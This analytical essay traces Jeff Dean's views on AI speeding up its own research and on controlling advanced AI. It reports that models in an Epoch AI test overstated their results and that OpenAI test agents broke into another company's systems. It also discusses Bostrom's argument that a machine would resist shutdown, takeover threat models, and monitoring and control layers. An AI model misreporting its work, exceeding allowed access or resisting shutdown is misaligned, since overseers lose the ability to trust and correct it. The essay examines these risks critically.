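Testing ideas 100 times faster would speed up AI progress by less than 100 times. Shazeer pointed out that the largest experiments don't speed up. A laboratory runs each of them once, and then its best people study the result to work out what happened. He also said that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time. If small experiments took up half the time between one model and the next, making them 100 times faster would only roughly double the pace, because the other half would take as long as before.

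The second part of the loop involves hardware. Designing a chip took Google 12 to 18 months and about 150 people. Dean hoped that a few people could do it much faster with an automated search, which would extend the work at issue in the Chatterjee dispute. Chip designers could then plan for the algorithms researchers would want in six to nine months, instead of guessing two or more years ahead.

Fabrication time limits how short the chip development cycle can become. Dean said the most advanced chips took three to five months to make, and that the time was growing because they had more layers of metal. If design took no time, a cycle of 18 months' design and four months' fabrication would still take four months, making it about five and a half times as fast. Patel observed that training runs take about as long as fabrication, so a company could do both at once. Dean agreed that this was possible,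 and added that new algorithms can run on existing chips in the meantime. Fabrication therefore limits the hardware side of the loop much more than the software side.

Patel described a future in which the gap between generations fell from two years to six months, then three, then one. Shazeer found this plausible. Asked about demand for computing in 2030, Shazeer said world economic output would almost certainly rise a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise by 2030 would require the economy to more than double every year, and it normally grows by about 3 percent. Dean said, "I'm not sure I agree completely", but thought that getting even partway there would take a huge amount of computing.

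By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz concluded that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

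A twofold speed-up in AI research falls far short of an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop could stall at the second stage if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without such a shortage is evidence against economists who expected limited computing power to hold research back severely. But the shortage could still come later, and the value of some algorithms may be clear only at a larger scale, a limit Shazeer also saw. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

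Others doubt that AI can take over the creative part of the work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

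Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published method. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results. The test covered only one method, and another might have given a different score. The result is evidence against a loop that runs without people, at least for the models tested, but in Dean's version researchers still decided which ideas went into the next model.

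### Did the junior engineer arrive?

Dean's most quoted forecast came in May 2025, at an event for startup founders. In *LIVE*, Sequoia Capital's recording of the session, an audience member asks how far away we are from an AI that works around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. Dean replies "Not that far" and, when pressed, says it is "probably possible in the next year-ish". In its summary, Sequoia turned this into a bold prediction that such systems would exist within a year.

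Dean also said that a virtual engineer would need to write code, run tests, track down performance problems and use the tools that human engineers learn from more experienced colleagues. He thought it could learn much of this by reading documentation and trying things out in simulated environments, though he didn't know how capable this would make it.

For self-contained programming work, the forecast came true roughly on time. METR's figure of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about two working days, came three months before the forecast's one-year deadline. That same month, Dean told Latent Space that engineers could now delegate "pretty complex things" to coding tools and compared managing many agents to managing 50 interns. He was not a neutral judge, but METR's measurements support him.

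But the person in the audience had asked for more than this. A junior engineer takes on a vague request, works out what the team needs and gets most of it right without someone checking every piece. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how agents do on such work. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks OpenAI's staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The best models METR tested managed tasks many times longer at a similar success rate. The most likely reason is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and checkable answers, while real assignments often don't.

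The results were also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. Speed and efficiency matter a great deal in such code, and performance debugging was one of the skills Dean had said a virtual engineer would need.

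In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch is a research group, not a software company, so this is only indirect evidence about engineers. Together with OpenAI's figures, though, it suggests that 18 months after Dean's forecast, AI could do much of a junior engineer's coding but could not be trusted with the whole job.

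## Whether advanced AI can be kept under control

Noticing when a change goes wrong becomes more important as AI contributes more to its own development. Dean barely treated this as a problem in 2018, but by 2024 he described it as a hard engineering problem that people could solve.

### Jobs before superintelligence

When Ford asked Dean in 2018 what people should worry about, Dean began with jobs. He said computers could suddenly do many things, in many occupations at once, that they couldn't do four or five years earlier, and he wanted governments to help people retrain. In 2016 he had sat on a White House committee of about 20 machine learning experts and 20 economists that discussed the subject. When asked whether the world might need a universal basic income, he said he didn't know.

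Dean then brought up superintelligence himself, saying he was "not as worried" about the version described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a very capable machine would have reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. In his account, a machine with enough ability and a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous even if it were not hostile, and if it improved quickly, its makers might not get a chance to correct the goal.

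Dean was calm because he thought researchers could shape how society uses machine learning, and that if they chose well the results would be "fantastic". This doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, because good choices about use protect people from careless or malicious users, while Bostrom was worried about a machine that doesn't do what its makers chose. Still, Dean's remark was one sentence in a long interview, at a time when language models struggled to write a coherent page.

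In another 2018 interview (Saunders 2019, in *First Person*), Dean talked about biased training data and said people should be able to delete the data that companies hold on them. But those were the subjects Saunders asked about, so the interview is poor evidence of how Dean ranked the risks.

Ford also asked about regulation, suggesting that a small team, perhaps at Google, might develop AGI and end up deciding for everyone. Dean thought regulation had a role but wanted experts to inform it, since governments tend to lag behind the technology and "knee-jerk reactions" rarely help. He cited the AI Principles as a sign of Google's care. This was a weak answer to Ford's worry, because many of the experts work for the companies that new rules would bind, and a company can rewrite its own principles at any time, as Google did in 2025.

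### ChatGPT and Hinton's departure

Dean was more cautious about products. At a company meeting in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by keeping its similar model, LaMDA, from the public. According to Entrepreneur, Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". He acknowledged that a conversational system "really strikes a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022), but immediately turned to its problems.

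This caution gave way to competition the following March, when Google released its own chatbot, Bard. The caution was also about releasing a model to users rather than about building a stronger one.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, also quotes an interview from that March in which Hinton said he had once expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He thought computers might soon come up with ideas for improving themselves, and said people would have to think hard about how to control that.

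In a statement, Dean thanked Hinton for a decade of work and said Google had been one of the first companies to publish AI principles. He said the company was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". Dean neither accepted nor rejected Hinton's proposed condition for further scaling. Hinton had made that easy by writing, in a tweet quoted by WHDH, that Google "has acted very responsibly" and that he had left so that he could speak without considering the effect on the company. Dean was speaking to the press for Google, so the statement is better evidence of the company's position than of his own.

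Later that month, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Dean almost certainly did not sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It lists hundreds of names, with the best known mostly near the top, and his is not among them. Several of his Google colleagues signed, including James Manyika, Jay Yagnik and Marian Croak, so the company evidently didn't stop its executives from signing. Dean was also willing to sign public letters, and had signed two against autonomous weapons. But people decline to sign statements for many reasons, including the wording, so his absence doesn't show that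 he thought the risk negligible.

### The middle way

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) is Dean's fullest written treatment of AI's effects on society. His eight co-authors included John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, and David Patterson, Dean's ally in the dispute over carbon estimates. The group interviewed two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and the former national security adviser Susan Rice.

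"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives", a 2024 paper Dean co-wrote, says AI researchers risk splitting into those who want no interference and those who want too much regulation. It proposes that researchers instead deliberately steer the technology towards the public good, and lists 18 projects to aim for, including a fact-checking aid for journalists and audits of AI systems that specify which tests an auditor must run.

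Much of the paper is about catching errors. Cuéllar and colleagues preferred AI tools that make workers more productive over ones that replace them, partly because workers can then step in if the AI goes wrong. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, they wanted randomized trials before wide release and monitoring afterwards. For power grids and air traffic control, they wanted safety and security testing, along with backups and fail-safes.

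They were more specific about regulation than Dean had been with Ford. They suggested that careful readings of existing law might handle 80 to 90 percent of the policy problems. Fraud laws still apply when a company uses AI to commit fraud, for example, and the US Food and Drug Administration already regulates medical devices that use AI. New rules would cover the rest, including the danger that people strip the safeguards from advanced models to develop better cyberattacks. They pointed out that in the 1960s the US government had set safety and emissions standards for cars that a manufacturer might have found hard to adopt alone.

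This is a sensible program for AI that people use as a tool, and it would require more of companies than its critics might expect from a paper co-written by a Google executive. But the group set AGI aside after less than a page, noting only that progress towards it might speed up both the benefits and the risks they discussed. They also advised readers to assume that AI progress would continue or accelerate. If that is the best assumption, policymakers most needed to prepare for the systems the group left out.

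Cuéllar and colleagues also observed that people often discover a technology's harmful side effects only after it is in wide use, with social networks as the main example. This weakens their own case, because monitoring after release is a good answer to harm that society can reverse but little help if the first serious failure is permanent, which is what Hinton and Bostrom feared. Cuéllar had signed the extinction statement the year before, so the omission doesn't mean that the whole group dismissed the danger.

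### Aircraft that redesign themselves

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean discussed AI speeding up its own development. Patel asked him how the possibility of a fast feedback loop changed his approach to more intelligent systems.

Dean first mentioned misinformation and automated hacking, and said Google wanted to put as many safeguards in place as it could. He called its AI principles "a pretty nice framework" for such decisions. He seems to have said this in December 2024, before Google revised the principles in February 2025, though the interview came out just after the revision. His praise was therefore for the old text and is not evidence that he approved of the changes.

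Patel replied that if a model spreads misinformation, the company can fix the mistake by retraining the model, but a misaligned model that helps to build its successors might write code that serves some other aim. Within a couple of years, he said, there could be millions of copies of a system as able as Dean.

Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He thought both camps tended to treat the outcome as inevitable, when developers could use policy and technical safeguards to steer away from a future in which "the computer will take over". His position had shifted somewhat since 2018, and he now counted a takeover among the outcomes that engineers should design against.

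However, Dean's description of the worried camp was unfair, because Hinton wanted companies to establish control before scaling up, which is an attempt to steer. A position also isn't more likely to be right because it falls between two extremes. If a bridge might collapse, people need to know how likely that is and what the engineers have done about it, and they can't learn either by averaging the most and least alarmed opinions.

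Dean's better argument was a comparison with aircraft software, which has a good safety record despite the risks of flying. The comparison is persuasive because engineers made flying safe without first proving that nothing could go wrong. They specified what each part had to do, tested hardest where a failure could bring down the plane, built in backups, and investigated every crash. AI developers would be much more careful than they are now if they worked to that standard.

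Patel objected that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and gets back version 1,000 a couple of years later. Aviation engineers certify a fixed design, and a design that keeps changing needs repeated certification. Aviation differs from AI in other ways too. Aircraft programmers can trace a piece of code to the requirement it meets, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a language model, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do. Government regulators approve an airliner before it carries passengers. The industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents that killed hundreds of people at a time, and nobody could learn that way from an accident that humanity didn't survive.

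Shazeer took the danger of a fast loop more seriously than Dean did, and hoped that language models could check the output of other models and flag anything dangerous. He argued that they could do this because analyzing text is easier than generating it. He added that companies have a commercial reason to get good at this, because safety problems limit what they can release.

Checking work is often easier than creating it, as when a reader follows a proof they could never have found. But it's easier to hide a flaw in a large program than to find one, and a checker trained the same way as the model it inspects may share its blind spots. Patel made the related point that AI would eventually write much of the checking software too. He asked what Dean and Shazeer would want to know for certain before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research, and which test they would run first.

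Dean proposed keeping people in charge of the decisions. A system could explore research ideas and gather results, and then a person would decide whether a new algorithm went into the core code. That would give Google the benefits of a system that can improve itself "with human oversight". Google would also learn what a model could do and how it was likely to behave, and would hold back harmful models. Dean noted that when people can use a model only through the company's interface, the company can see how they use it and set limits. He said none of this was easy, but he thought it was possible.

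A human decision is worth a good deal if the person understands the change, but much less if they see only a summary and a better test score, particularly when the system behind the change also wrote the summary. The models in Epoch AI's later research test overstated their results without any evident plan to deceive anyone.

Controlling access is a good defense against malicious customers, but Google can't watch its models on classified military networks, and it releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which anyone can run and alter on their own computers. Controlling access also doesn't protect against a misaligned model used inside the company, where the feedback loop would begin.

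Neither man named a test that a model must pass before helping to build its successor, or explained how anyone would recover if the safeguards failed once. When Patel asked about a million evil copies of Jeff Dean, Dean joked, "Where do we get the training data?"

### What Google DeepMind's researchers proposed

In April 2025, two months after the interview came out, Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and colleagues at Dean's laboratory tried to answer these questions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They named existential risks among the harms they wanted to prevent and concentrated on two causes, misuse by people and misaligned models.

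Their plan against misalignment has two layers. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too complex for them to judge alone. In case this has failed, they also restrict and monitor the model, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee. The second layer goes further than anything Dean told Patel, because it is meant to work even when the model is trying to get around it.

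Shah and colleagues also thought it plausible that automated research could set off a runaway loop, leaving very little time to notice and fix problems. They assumed that capabilities would rise fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, so that developers could try out safeguards on weaker models first. Much of the plan fails if that assumption is wrong. Even if it's right, a loop could increase research effort so fast that each test is out of date within weeks.

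The paper supports Dean's claim that control is an engineering problem, since it divides the work into parts that engineers can build and test. It gives less support to his confidence, because it describes itself as a roadmap and many of the research problems as still open.

### The safeguards in practice

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro cast doubt on one of Dean's safeguards, testing before release. The company opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until 16 April. A model card is a document in which a developer reports its tests and a model's known limits. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. Outside experts complained that the six-page card left out too much. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment to be open about such testing, which it had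 made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Because of the delay, the public had to rely on Google's word about the tests for three weeks, though this doesn't show that Google skipped them. An airline can't fly passengers on a new aircraft and send the regulator its paperwork later, so Google fell short of the standard implied by the comparison that Dean, a co-lead of Gemini, had chosen.

Controlling customers' access is less effective at preventing failures inside a laboratory. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR described the incident in a report that August. Cuéllar and colleagues had warned in 2024 that large numbers of interacting agents might behave in unexpected ways.

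Meanwhile, people were handing more of the research over to AI agents. By November 2026, agents controlled part of the computing power Google DeepMind used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. This is compatible with Dean's rule if people still approve every change to the code, but an agent that decides which experiments to run also influences which results people see.

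### Discovery Loop

Dean can now set the rules himself, as a founder of Discovery Loop with Ghemawat and two other researchers from Google, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company aims to automate the whole research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the result and trying again. It is starting with machine learning and will use what it builds to improve its own technology, which is the feedback loop that Patel asked about. It will then move on to fields such as medicine and solar energy.

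The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk Dean gave at Stanford the day after he announced his departure, describes that purpose as advancing science and sharing the results. This legal status would give Dean some legal protection if he delayed a profitable but risky release, but it doesn't require him to test a model or keep a person in charge of it.

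In December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion. The investors included Alphabet, Google's parent company, and more than 200 individuals, among them Hennessy and Hinton. Hinton's investment is surprising, given his 2023 warning about computers that improve themselves. He may trust Dean more than he trusts others who would do the same work, or he may have wanted to back an old colleague. Without an explanation from him, his investment is not an endorsement of the company's safeguards.

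Neither Dean's announcement nor the company's home page mentions safety testing or human oversight. Both are partly recruitment material, and Huxiu reports that Dean discussed self-improving AI in the Stanford talk, so the omission doesn't prove that he has no plan. But the emphasis has changed since 2024, when Cuéllar and colleagues proposed an AI "collaborator" for scientists because they wanted to keep a human involved, partly for safety. Discovery Loop promises systems that can "automatically solve important problems".

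Dean wrote that the company had built its own systems for storing code and scheduling experiments, which gave it complete control over how changes were made and let it improve its technology automatically. A human reviewer would need good records of every change. He also reported that a team that had grown to 43 people had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops in under four months. That is roughly one loop a day for each employee, few enough for someone to look at every result. The company intends to run thousands of experiments in parallel, and Dean did not specify in his announcement which changes will need a person's approval.
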